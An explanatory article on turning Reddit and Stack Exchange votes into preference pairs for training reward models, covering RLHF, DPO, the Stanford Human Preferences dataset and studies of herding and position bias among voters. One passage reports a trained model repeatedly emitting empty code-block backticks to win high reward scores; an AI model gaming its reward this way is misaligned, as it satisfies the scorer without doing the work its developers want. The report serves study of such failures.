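# Forum votes as preference data for AI, and what replaces them as forums decline

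## How reward models use comparisons, and what a forum vote records

Preference data are records of which of two answers somebody liked better. Developers train AI language models on them to bring the models' replies closer to what people want, and public web forums were once a large free source. Readers vote answers up or down on the discussion site Reddit and on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose largest member is the programming site Stack Overflow. Researchers turned those votes into millions of training examples. Stack Overflow now gets a small fraction of the new questions it once did, and developers have turned to other sources, including paid raters and other AI models. How much the forums' decline matters depends on how good votes were as judgements, which in turn depends on how training uses judgements.

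### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. That text contains good work and bad, and the model learns to produce both. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding assistant, which should recognise common programming mistakes in order to correct them, but should write code like the rare high-quality examples in its training data. Developers can train a model towards the better work by paying experts to write good answers for it to imitate. But it is often easier to get people to say which of two existing answers is better.

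Developers usually start by training a model to imitate good answers. They then have it write two answers to each of a set of prompts and ask people to choose the one they prefer. Each choice produces a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the preferred one. Developers use many such pairs to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. They then use the scores to train the main model further. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

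The reward model is often a copy of the language model with one extra layer on top, which outputs a single number instead of a next word. No person ever supplies that number. People supply only choices, so the developers need a formula that connects scores to choices, and the popular one is the Bradley-Terry model. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

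P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. Then e^1.2 is about 3.32 and e^0.2 is about 1.22, and 3.32 divided by their sum is about 0.73. The reward model in effect predicts that A will win 73% of the time. Training tries to reduce a loss, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. If the judge chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the judge chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. If the two scores were equal, the loss would be about 0.69 whichever the judge chose.

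Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all pairs. Each pair pushes the score of the option the judge chose up and the other score down, with a strength equal to the probability the model had given to the other outcome. In the example, that strength is 0.27 if the judge chose A and 0.73 if the judge chose B, so a choice the model had rated less likely moves the scores more.

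Since only the difference counts, scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction. The scores therefore have no natural zero. Adding ten points to every cooking answer would not change any predicted choice, so the score of a cooking answer cannot be compared with the score of a law answer. The label records which answer the judge preferred but not how strongly, so a judge who barely preferred A and a judge who found B useless contribute the same thing to this loss.

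In the last step, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the main model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers and its scores are only accurate for similar ones. The penalty also stops the main model from repeating a few high-scoring replies.

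Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses the same preference pairs but no separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely the main model has become to write it since DPO training began, puts this score into the Bradley-Terry formula, and trains the main model directly on the pairs.

Neither method depends on where the labels come from. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that they can come from human annotators, other language models, or the relative votes on public comments. Both methods treat every label as if somebody had looked at two answers and picked one, which is a fair description of what paid raters do.

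### What a paid comparison looks like

In commissioned annotation, a developer recruits and pays people to make preference judgements. The standard early example is HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, where "HH" stands for "helpful" and "harmless". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the collection process. In a chat window, a worker asked a language model for help with any text-based task, such as editing a document or talking through a decision. At each turn, the model produced two replies, and the worker chose the more helpful and honest one to continue the conversation. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons.

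In a separate task, the workers tried to provoke the model into harmful replies, such as by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the *more* harmful of two replies, so their pick marks the one a harmless assistant should avoid. In both tasks, the workers could say how strongly they preferred a reply. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so the dataset has no ties. It has about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm.

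Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where the team invited highly rated workers in the United States. Others came from the freelance platform Upwork. When the team first reviewed the workers, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. The team vetted workers by spot-checking the quality and variety of their writing, guessing that people who held interesting conversations would also be better judges. It told them that "lying isn't helpful" but otherwise let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and it did not expect them to do much fact-checking.

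### How voting works on the forums

On both Stack Exchange and Reddit, readers can vote an answer up or down, and the site shows the net result as a community score. On Stack Exchange, the score is upvotes minus downvotes. Reddit adds one to that, so a comment with no votes has a score of 1, according to the documentation of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a collection of training pairs made from Reddit votes. Reddit also slightly alters the scores it displays to make manipulation harder, as Online Tech Tips explains. A net score does not show how divided the voters were, because twelve upvotes and four downvotes produce the same score as eight upvotes and no downvotes.

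The two sites have had quite different rules about who can vote. For most of its history, Stack Overflow required users to have 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote. Users earn reputation largely through other people's upvotes, so most of the votes in its archive come from people who had posted something that others found useful. Stack Overflow has since opened voting to all users through what it calls "free votes" (Stack Overflow, 2025). On Reddit, anyone with an account can vote. Each user has one vote per post and can switch it later, according to the journal article *What Is Reddit?*.

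Stack Overflow users lose some reputation when they downvote an answer, whereas Reddit users lose nothing. *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009), a post on Stack Overflow's company blog, said that downvotes were probably much rarer on Stack Overflow for this reason. It also mentioned a limit of 30 votes per user per day. A low score there may therefore mean only that few people voted.

Scores affect the order in which readers see answers. Stack Overflow's *Vote Early, Vote Often* (2010) explained that the vote buttons are so prominent partly because votes move good content to the top and wrong content to the bottom. Reddit's "top" order puts the highest score first, which helps comments that arrived early and had longer to collect votes. In October 2009 Reddit added a "best" order, which the post *New best comment sorting system* recommended because it makes good late comments easier to see.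 "Best" uses both the share of positive votes and the number of votes, so a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote can rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes. The Pew Research Center notes that a comment with more downvotes than upvotes may be hidden, depending on the reader's settings.

Stack Exchange has a second signal that Reddit lacks. The person who asked the question can mark one answer as "accepted", and can move or remove the mark at any time. The help page on Meta Stack Exchange, the network's site for discussing itself, tells askers to choose the answer they personally found most helpful. Accepting an answer is optional, and Stack Overflow's *Why Can’t I Accept My Own Answer?* (2008) called it a little informal "thank you". Most sites in the network pin the accepted answer to the top of the page, but Stack Overflow no longer does.

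The asker and the voters can disagree widely about which answer is best. Stack Overflow awards its Populist badge to people whose answer scores more than twice as high as an accepted answer that itself scored above 10. Stack Overflow (2026) reported that 21 people earned the badge in February 2026, and that some of these answers take a different approach to the problem while others replace an outdated solution. An accepted mark can therefore reflect the asker's opinion on the day the problem was solved, while other people keep voting for years.

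### A vote beside a commissioned judgement

Forum voters differ from the workers who compared replies for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Anthropic knew who its workers were, could write to them, and could stop using those who did poor work. Forum voters are whoever happened to read the page and cared enough to click. There are far more of them, so the quirks of any small group affect the result less, but a researcher who downloads the scores learns nothing about who voted. HH-RLHF workers also judged replies to requests they had just typed themselves, whereas most forum voters judge answers to someone else's question.

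Forum voters and the HH-RLHF workers also judge different things. The workers had a loose instruction, while voters have even looser guidance that they don't have to follow. *Why is voting important?*, a help page for Stack Overflow's workplace version, Stack Internal, asks for upvotes on posts that are useful and clear and that show research effort, so a single vote combines three criteria. Reddit users vote for a wider range of reasons. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt that asks a language model to predict which of two Reddit answers got more upvotes. The prompt says that people upvote replies for being helpful and relevant but also for being interesting or entertaining, so a joke can earn the same upvote as a correct diagnosis. The gap between the sites may be narrowing, because in February 2026 Stack Overflow began to let all users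 post questions that ask for opinions and experience, which it used to close. An upvote on an answer to one of those questions can mean only that the voter agrees.

Forum voters can usually see what earlier voters thought, because the score appears beside the voting arrows and the order of the page gives a further hint. This can lead to herding, the tendency to vote in line with the score already shown. Workers on HH-RLHF, by contrast, chose between two new replies without seeing any earlier ratings. Reddit's recent changes do little to alter what voters see. Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, reported in October that the site was moving towards requiring visitors to log in, with the homepage still open to others. That restricts who can read the scores, but voters already had to log in.

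Forum voters need not compare answers, and this is the difference that matters most for the mathematics. Say two answers to the same question have scores of 40 and 12. A researcher can compare the two tallies and record a preference pair in which the first answer wins, even though perhaps no reader compared the answers themselves. Many may have arrived from a search engine, read the first answer, found that it worked, upvoted it and left. A reader who did this widened the gap by a point, while one who upvoted both answers left it unchanged.

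A reward model's probability means something different when the model is trained on forum scores instead of direct comparisons. After training on HH-RLHF, a prediction of 0.73 means that about 73 in 100 similar workers would pick the first reply if they saw both. With forum scores, it means a 73% chance that the first answer ended up with the higher score, which depends on when the answer was posted and how many people saw it, as well as on its quality. The asker's accepted mark is closer to a direct comparison, since one person with a known problem picks one answer from those on the page. But each question has at most one accepted answer, the asker often picks it before later answers are posted, and the asker can also see the scores.

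People wrote the answers in the forum archives that researchers first used, while language models wrote the replies in HH-RLHF. Forum answers can contain things that a model would not have produced, such as a mechanic's trick or a historian's source. But a reward model trained only on human posts must later score a language model's writing, which was not in its training data. HH-RLHF avoids much of this mismatch because its pairs came from models similar to the ones Anthropic went on to train. When the pairs used for DPO come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the model to imitate the preferred answers. This is a partial remedy, since the model then starts out writing text closer to what the judges saw.

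## The Stanford Human Preferences dataset: votes turned into training pairs

Before Anthropic published HH-RLHF, its researchers tried using forum votes to prepare models for training on paid comparisons. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem that good human judgements are expensive, so a developer may have only a few hundred or a few thousand preference pairs for the task that matters. The researchers added a stage between ordinary language training and training on those pairs. In this stage, called preference model pre-training, the model learned to score text from millions of public examples.

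### Votes as a warm-up for scarce data

Stack Exchange supplied 5.8 million training pairs, Reddit 1.1 million and Wikipedia 1.4 million. The Wikipedia pairs came from edits that undid suspected vandalism, not from votes, and the team counted the restored text as better. On Reddit, the team took two replies at the same point in a discussion and counted the one with more upvotes as better. It used only subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that it expected to have good data, including AskHistorians and Showerthoughts.

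For Stack Exchange, the team gave each answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with a negative tally got −1. An answer needs roughly twice as many votes to score one point higher. Answers with 40 and 12 upvotes score 5 and 4, so the first is preferred. If the asker had accepted the second answer, both would score 5 and the team would have left the pair out, because it only paired answers with different scores.

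The team then trained the models on small preference sets and tested them on seven tasks, such as choosing the better of two summaries and judging whether an action was morally acceptable. With 500 pairs per task, the warm-up clearly improved accuracy in models with more than about 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside a model) but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the larger models still gained, but less.

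Most of these tasks have little to do with forum answers. A side experiment with the Reddit pairs suggests that the models' gains did not come just from reading more forum text. Models that only learned to imitate the better comments did about as well as models with no warm-up, while models that learned from both imitation and comparison did better. Comparison alone helped when there were very few final pairs and hurt when there were more. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on comparisons picks up trivial cues, such as length.

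The warm-up worked even better when the team discarded part of the ranking. The team made two new pairs from each original pair. The first contained the winning answer twice, one copy labeled "GOOD" and the other "BAD", and the model had to score the "GOOD" copy higher. The second contained the losing answer twice, with the same labels, and the model had to score the "BAD" copy higher. Compared with the ranked warm-up, this version raised accuracy on the final tasks by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000.

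The team's explanation is that a ranked warm-up teaches the model a fixed order, which it must unlearn if the final task ranks things differently. To test this, the researchers made up a ranking of 676 two-letter symbols, trained models on increasingly scrambled versions of it, and then trained them on the true ranking. With more scrambling, the models needed more examples in the second step, and heavy scrambling was worse than no warm-up. Labeling the top half good and the bottom half bad worked about as well as a moderately scrambled ranking. If the explanation is right, votes are useful for telling good answers from bad ones, but a forum's exact ranking of answers is a poor guide to what people prefer elsewhere.

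### How Stanford built its pairs

Anthropic's team ignored posting times, even though earlier answers have more time to collect votes. Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues at Stanford designed the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) to address that problem.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset draws on 18 subreddits, each with at least 100,000 subscribers and posts that usually asked a question or gave an instruction. Subreddits were chosen only if readers were expected to value answers for being helpful and the answers had some objective basis. These criteria admitted askscience but excluded AskAmericans, where answers draw on personal experience.

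Reddit makes it hard to get beyond the top 1,000 posts in a subreddit, so the team took those and used Reddit's search to find the 25 most similar posts to each one. This gave up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. The team dropped edited posts, posts that were just links, posts with adult content, and posts from 2023 or later. It also dropped anything by moderators or deleted users, and any comment by the person who wrote the post. A post needed a score of at least 10, and a comment needed at least 2, meaning one net upvote. The team took at most 50 comments per post so that a few huge threads would not dominate, though even 50 comments make 1,225 possible pairs.

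The last rule, the timestamp rule, accepts a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later. That comment had less time to collect votes, so readers presumably liked it more. One line of Stanford's documentation mistakenly describes the preferred comment as the earlier one, but the introduction and the field definitions state the rule as given here. For example, the time-gap field counts the seconds from the losing comment to the winning one and can never be negative.

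These steps left 385,563 pairs. Subreddits contribute between 3,041 pairs (asksocialscience) and 62,888 (askengineers), and about a quarter of all pairs are about cooking or baking. Stanford warns that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources. It names AskHistorians as an exception because moderators there expect citations, but less than 1% of the pairs come from that subreddit.

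In July 2023 the group uploaded a larger version, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* (2023), with 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites. The Reddit data was scraped under terms that Reddit has since tightened. The Stack Exchange data has looser filters, because the team considered those sites better moderated. A question there needs a score of only 5, and an answer can have any score except zero.

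One of the SHP-2 pairs comes from Academia Stack Exchange, where a user asked what to say if an author asks whether you anonymously reviewed their paper. The first answer mentioned a published paper that thanked its once-anonymous referee by name, and concluded that it is fine to tell the truth. About six hours and 24 minutes later, another user told the story of the physicist Howard Percy Robertson, who reviewed a paper by Einstein and apparently never admitted it. The first answer has a score of 2 and the second has 5. Because the later answer has the higher score, the pair passes the timestamp rule, and the Robertson story is labeled as preferred. If the earlier answer had scored higher, the rule would have discarded the pair.

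Each pair also has a score ratio, which is the preferred answer's score divided by the other answer's score. Here it is 5 divided by 2, or 2.5. The difference is only three votes, although the ratio makes it look like a clear win. Some of those voters may also have enjoyed the story more than the advice.

### How well models predict the votes

Stanford trained two models, called SteamSHP, on SHP and the helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF. The larger one has 3 billion parameters and picked the preferred answer in 72.8% of test pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The smaller one has 780 million parameters and got 72.0%. Nearly quadrupling the size added less than one percentage point, which suggests that something other than size limits accuracy, and noise in the votes is an obvious candidate. The test pairs came from posts the models had not seen in training. According to ATYUN's *SteamSHP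 flan t5 xl*, a copy of the larger model's documentation, the test excluded about a tenth of the pairs because they were too long for the model to read.

Accuracy varies by subject, and Stanford gives a range of 65–80% across subreddits for a model of this kind. ATYUN lists the larger SteamSHP model's accuracy as 67.4% on askbaking and 80.7% on legaladvice. The model got 80.0% on askphysics but 71.1% on askscience, so votes on scientific subjects are not always easier to predict.

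A model trained on one subreddit learns little that is useful on an unrelated one. For example, Stanford advises against training on cooking questions and testing on questions about cars. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) classes SHP as specialised data for online forums and a Stack Exchange dataset as data for software engineering, in contrast to general-purpose sets like HH-RLHF. A developer who wants to train a general reward model on votes therefore needs votes on many subjects, which is an argument for the breadth of SHP-2.

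Training on more pairs from the same subject can make a model less accurate. The Stanford team trained one model on all the askculinary pairs and another only on those with a score ratio of at least 2, with no more than five pairs from any post. The second model was more accurate on test pairs with ratios below 3.5 and almost as accurate on those above. Pairs with close scores seem to add more noise than information. But the team applied both filters at once, so the score ratio may not explain all of the improvement. The five-pair limit also keeps the model from memorising comments that appear in many pairs.

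### Using the size of a lead

A cut-off at 2 discards close contests but treats all the remaining ones alike. Two other projects used vote counts differently.

Edward Beeching and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face trained StackLLaMA, a version of Meta's LLaMA model, to answer Stack Exchange questions. Their guide, *StackLlama*, explains that they chose the site because gathering human feedback is complex and expensive, while these answers already have votes. They used Anthropic's logarithmic scores but, according to *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), also gave −1 to answers with no upvotes. They took at most ten pairs per question, and the processing steps in Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired* include no check on posting times. According to Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, they trained the reward model on 100,000 pairs, kept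 another 50,000 for testing, and then trained the main model with PPO.

Rounding removes many pairs with close scores, but the loss treats the remaining pairs the same no matter how far apart their scores are. In a few runs, the reward suddenly jumped while the main model mostly repeated the three backticks that mark a block of code. Stack Exchange answers with code usually rank higher than those without, so the reward model had learned to give the backticks high scores even with no code between them. The makers say that this was rare and that the penalty for drifting from the starting model should usually prevent it.

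In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), Rosset, Zheng and colleagues tested StackLLaMA's reward model on human judgements of long answers from another dataset, WebGPT. It matched the human choice 56.1% of the time. Always picking the longer answer would have matched it 56.7% of the time. Some drop was likely because the questions were unlike those on Stack Exchange, but the model had learned almost nothing from the votes that carried over. Part of what it had learned may have been to score longer answers higher. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports a strong correlation between length and reward for reward models trained on three datasets, one of which consisted of 100,000 Stack Exchange pairs.

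Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, kept the close contests but told the model how close they were. Ordinary DPO training treats the preferred answer as certain to be better, however narrow its lead. Cho, Park and Lee replaced that certainty with an estimate. If the two answers have scores v₁ and v₂, the target probability that the first is better is

(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

The constant c, set to 1, pulls the estimate towards one half when there are few votes. The formula comes from assuming that every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any votes arrive, then averaging those probabilities, weighted by how likely each is given the votes. For the Academia pair it gives 6/9, or 0.67. Scores of 50 and 20 have the same ratio but give 0.71, because there is more evidence.

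The table applies the three methods to the same pairs of scores, leaving accepted marks aside.

| Scores | Score ratio | SteamSHP (ratio of at least 2) | StackLLaMA's rounded scores | VPO's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2 | 2.5 | kept | 3 and 2 | 0.67 |
| 50 and 20 | 2.5 | kept | 6 and 4 | 0.71 |
| 15 and 14 | 1.07 | dropped | 4 and 4 (no pair) | 0.52 |
| 14 and 9 | 1.56 | dropped | 4 and 3 | 0.60 |
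| 101 and 9 | 11.2 | kept | 7 and 3 | 0.91 |

When labels treat the preference as certain, DPO can always lower its loss by pushing the two answers' scores further apart, because the Bradley-Terry probability gets closer to 1 but never reaches it. With a target of 0.60, the loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly 0.60, which takes a score gap of ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. In general, the best gap is ln((v₁ + c)/(v₂ + c)), which is close to ln(v₁/v₂) when both answers have many votes.

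Cho and colleagues trained two models on SHP and had GPT-4 Turbo compare their answers with those of the same models before preference training. Ordinary DPO made LLaMA 7B worse, with its answers winning only 42.1% of comparisons on SHP questions and 32.7% on general instructions. The vote-based version won 51.8% and 55.4%, but these fell to 41.4% and 49.6% after correcting for length, so it was still no better than the original model. With the smaller Pythia 2.8B, the vote-based version beat ordinary DPO on SHP questions by half a point, well within the margin of error.

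The estimate also treats scores of 5 and 2 as seven independent choices between the two answers. Forum votes aren't made that way, so a target of 0.91 is likely to be overconfident. The formula doesn't account for why people voted, either. Cho and colleagues give the example of a question about why shower water feels different on the head and the body. A short remark about nerves, which told readers to look up a diagram, scored 21, and an explanation of how hair absorbs heat scored 9. The formula lowers the preference for the remark from certainty to 0.69 but doesn't reverse it.

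### What the timestamp rule removes and what it adds

Suppose a comment's score is its appeal multiplied by the number of people who saw it. If a later comment had a smaller audience and still scored higher, its appeal must be greater. If the earlier comment scored higher, the reason could be either its appeal or its audience, so we can't tell which comment is more appealing. Under this simple assumption, the rule works and removes exactly the pairs in which a head start could have decided the result.

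The rule discards a lot of data, including many of the best answers. If five comments have final scores of 30, 12, 18, 5 and 9, in the order people posted them, they make ten pairs, and the rule keeps only two, 18 over 12 and 9 over 5. The comment with 30 points does not appear in the data because it was posted first and no later comment outscored it.

The assumption about audiences can also fail. Reddit's "best" order can lift a good late comment above older ones, and more people may then see it than saw the comments below it. A few lucky early votes could be enough to lift a comment this way, and the rule would count the result as a real preference. On Stack Exchange, the head start often matters little. The two Academia answers date from 2017 and had years to collect votes, so a six-hour head start made hardly any difference to their total exposure. Their order on the page probably mattered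 more, and the rule does not correct for that.

Because SHP keeps only late winners, the preferred comment in every pair is also the later one, apart from exact ties in time. A model that could tell from the text which comment came later would get almost every label right without judging quality. The text may well contain clues to this, for instance when a comment corrects an earlier answer or opens with "as others have said". The same rule filtered the SteamSHP test pairs, so the 72.8% does not show how much the models rely on such clues. Pairs that the rule rejects could help settle this. One pair in SHP-2 has a gap of only two seconds, and there must be others with gaps just as small in which the earlier comment won. Exposure can hardly explain those wins, so a model that had learned to recognise quality should predict them about as well as the rest.

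The rule also favours busy threads, because a late comment can overtake an early one only while people are still reading and voting. This adds to the effect of starting from each subreddit's top posts. Every comment in SHP had at least one net upvote, so somebody liked even the losing comments. The training data therefore pairs good answers with better ones and rarely includes a bad one. SHP-2 partly fixes this by including Stack Exchange answers with negative scores, which the team took as a sign that an answer was wrong. The score ratio isn't useful for pairs with a negative score, since 6 divided by −2 is −3.

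Including bad answers in the training pairs seems to matter. Rosset and colleagues trained a small model on Stack Exchange upvotes alone and tested whether it ranked a question's real answers above answers to related questions. It scored 31.2 out of 100. When they added such off-topic answers to the training pairs as the rejected answers, the score rose to 64.3.

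## Experiments on what sways voters and paid raters

Comments with early upvotes tend to finish with high scores. This could be herding, or good comments could attract votes both early and late. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have added votes to comments at random, so that the comments with an extra vote were on average no better than the others.

### Random votes on real comments

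The best-known of these experiments is *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik et al., 2013). Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor worked with a news-discussion site similar to Reddit, which they could not name for legal reasons. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote as soon as it was posted. According to an article carried by the Brazilian site Observatório da Imprensa, they upvoted 4,049 comments and downvoted 1,942.

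The first person to see a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it had been given an upvote at random. For example, a reader with a 10% chance of upvoting a comment without the added upvote would have a chance of about 13% with it. The effect built up over time, and comments given the upvote finished with scores 25% higher on average. They were also 30% more likely to reach a very high score, MIT News reported.

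Random downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more downvotes, but also more upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting an unfair score, and the two roughly cancelled out. Duncan Watts, who had run earlier experiments on social influence, told MIT News that this would be easier to explain if people on the site were generally inclined to be positive.

A random upvote could raise a comment's score by changing people's opinions or by getting more of them to vote. Taylor explains in the blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the manipulated comments drew more votes, but the team found little evidence that they drew different kinds of voters. The same groups of users also gave a larger share of upvotes than before, so changed opinions account for at least part of the effect.

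Herding appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, IT, general news or "fun". If the same is true elsewhere, votes on programming answers may be less affected by herding than votes on political comments.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their software randomly upvoted, downvoted or left alone 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, then checked the scores four days later. An upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average but did not significantly raise the average for comments. A downvote lowered scores by 5% for posts and 37% for comments. Muchnik's team, by contrast, had found that other users corrected downvotes.

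The difference may come from how the two sites order comments. The site Muchnik studied listed them by time, so an extra vote changed a comment's score but not its position. Reddit sorts comments by votes and shows only the top 200 by default, so in a long thread a single downvote might hide a comment from people who would have voted it back up. The averages are also unreliable because a few comments get enormous scores. When Glenski and Weninger used tests less sensitive to these outliers, random upvotes did help comments, although the effect faded if the vote came an hour late.

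### Position, length and the accepted mark

The layout of a page can also sway readers. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) analysed votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities between 2009 and 2014. They used a dozen features of each answer to predict which one would get the next vote. The best predictors were the answer's position on the page and its share of the total words in all answers to the question. The answer's own word count had a slightly negative effect, so answers apparently benefited from taking up more of the page than the others. The author's reputation, the number of links and the readability of the text made little difference.

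An answer's position and its share of the total words predicted votes better as the number of answers grew from 2 to 20. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that people faced with many answers stop evaluating each one and rely on simple cues. Alternatively, the people who vote later, when there are more answers, may be less careful. The study could not fully separate these cues from quality, since better answers may also be longer and rank higher.

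The accepted mark also swayed voters. They already tended to favour the answer that the asker would later accept, but they favoured it more once it had the mark. The scoring formula that Anthropic used adds a point for acceptance, so it partly counts the asker's opinion twice, because the mark has already brought the answer extra votes. Askers also relied on an answer's place and word share even more than voters did, which makes acceptance a doubtful standard of quality.

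A change to Stack Overflow let researchers isolate the effect of an answer's position on votes. Until August 2009, the site listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest. After that, it listed them in random order. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, studied votes cast when two answers were tied. The older answer was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when the site always listed it first than when the order was random.

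The full effect of position is larger than 30%, because the older answer still came first half the time under random order. With 15 answers on the page, the older of the two tied answers got about 45% of their votes when it was always first and about 35% under random order. It must have got about 25% when it was second, so moving to first place nearly doubled its share. Averaged over both orders, whichever of the two came first got about 60% of their votes.

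The same researchers also paid Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents apiece to choose the most correct answer to each of ten questions from a Stack Exchange site for people learning English. The workers saw either two or eight answers in random order. Some saw no scores, while others saw made-up scores that ran from highest at the top to lowest at the bottom. Workers who saw scores chose the top answer 58% of the time when there were two answers, and one of the top four 68% of the time when there were eight.

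Once the researchers took position into account, the size of a fake score had no detectable effect. But showing scores strengthened workers' preference for the top answers, perhaps because they paid less attention to the rest. When workers could see scores, they moved their mouse over the lower answers about 5% less often.

Burghardt and colleagues then compared the workers' choices with 790,000 real votes from non-technical Stack Exchange sites on pages with two answers. The top answer's share of votes was almost the same in both. The real sites had put the answer with more votes on top, while the experiment had ordered the answers at random, so if real voters were mainly responding to quality, the top answer should have done better on the real sites. On pages with eight answers it did, so quality probably had some influence there.

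Reputation may matter more than the 2016 study found. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) used instrumental variables, a method that relies on changes in an answer's position or its author's reputation that are unrelated to the answer's quality. The estimated effect of the author's gold badges was about twice as large as with ordinary regression, the effect of the answer's initial position was up to 1.9 times as large, and the effect of early votes was about half as large. On Stack Exchange, at least, position seems to be a bigger problem than herding.

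### What a lucky vote does to a training pair

Suppose two equally good comments would each reach a score of 8, but a random early upvote lifts one of them to 10, matching the 25% average gain that Muchnik's team found. A dataset built from the final scores would then record a preference for that comment, with a score ratio of 1.25. This false preference can't be distinguished from a real one using the scores alone.

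The timestamp rule removes the pair only if the lucky comment was posted first. Otherwise, it keeps the pair and labels the lucky comment as preferred. A stray early downvote can have the same result. On Reddit, it could cut the earlier comment's score from 8 to 5, based on the average loss of 37%. A later comment with a score of 8 would then win by a ratio of 1.6, and the rule would keep that pair too.

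The rule may even increase the share of pairs decided by luck. When two comments are equally good, the earlier one will usually win because of its head start, and the rule discards that pair. In the equally good pairs that remain, something else helped the later comment or hurt the earlier one. The rule therefore removes the advantage of longer exposure but leaves herding in favour of later comments. It also does not correct for a later answer winning because of its place on the page, length, accepted mark or author's badges.

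Ignoring small leads gives more protection against such accidents. The filter for one of the Stanford models, which required a ratio of at least 2, would drop the 10–8 pair. StackLLaMA's rounding would drop it too, since both answers would score 3. VPO would keep the pair but set the target probability at 0.55, close to even odds. Position bias can produce larger leads. If first place brings an answer 60% of the votes, two equally good answers might finish with 12 and 8. The ratio of 1.5 is still too small for the Stanford filter, but the rounded scores would be 4 and 3, so StackLLaMA's method would keep the pair and count the first answer as better.

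In *GuessTheKarma*, Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) tested whether people prefer images with higher Reddit scores. An online game showed players two images from the same subreddit, without their scores, and asked which they preferred. Players made 20,674 judgements on 400 pairs, or about 50 per pair. The majority preferred the higher-scoring image in only 68% of pairs, but this rose to nearly 90% when one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit and the other was in the bottom half. People may judge written answers differently from images, but the result supports using only large score gaps as preference data.

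Another option is to correct the votes. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, estimate how people would have voted if every answer had been in the same place with an even split of earlier votes. They model each vote on an answer as

P(upvote) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D)

Here q is the answer's quality, R is the share of its earlier votes that were positive, L is its relative length and D is its rank on the page. The numbers λ, ν and β measure how strongly voters respond to these last three cues. The model estimates them and q together from the sequence of votes. It gives more weight to upvotes an answer received while low on the page and to votes against the majority. In a made-up example, two answers each got three upvotes, one while ranked first and the other while ranked second.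 The model estimated their qualities at 0.466 and 0.486, a slight advantage for the second-ranked answer.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 120 Stack Exchange communities. In 81% of them, the corrected ranking was closer than the raw scores to quality ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 79%, it was closer to a ranking based on how positive readers' comments were. But the agreement was weak even after correction. On Ask Ubuntu, the rank correlation with GPT-4o's ratings rose from 0.06 to 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical order. This suggests that the corrected votes, GPT-4o's ratings, or both are a poor guide to quality.

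The method also requires the order in which votes arrived. Stack Exchange releases enough data to reconstruct that order, but Reddit's public data gives only the score, so researchers cannot correct the Reddit pairs in the Stanford dataset with this method.

### Who votes and who is absent

Even a perfect correction would recover only the opinions of people who voted. Glenski and colleagues asked players of their game about their habits on Reddit. About 63% said they voted on posts, and 30% used Reddit without voting. Only 13% voted on the page for new submissions, where posts get their first votes. Since one early vote can noticeably change a post's final score, this small group has a lot of influence. The players were mostly heavy Reddit users, so ordinary readers probably vote even less.

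Most of the comments that Glenski and Weninger followed never got any votes from users. Users who do vote may not look closely at what they vote on. Dev and colleagues cite earlier research which found that most Reddit users do not read the articles they vote on.

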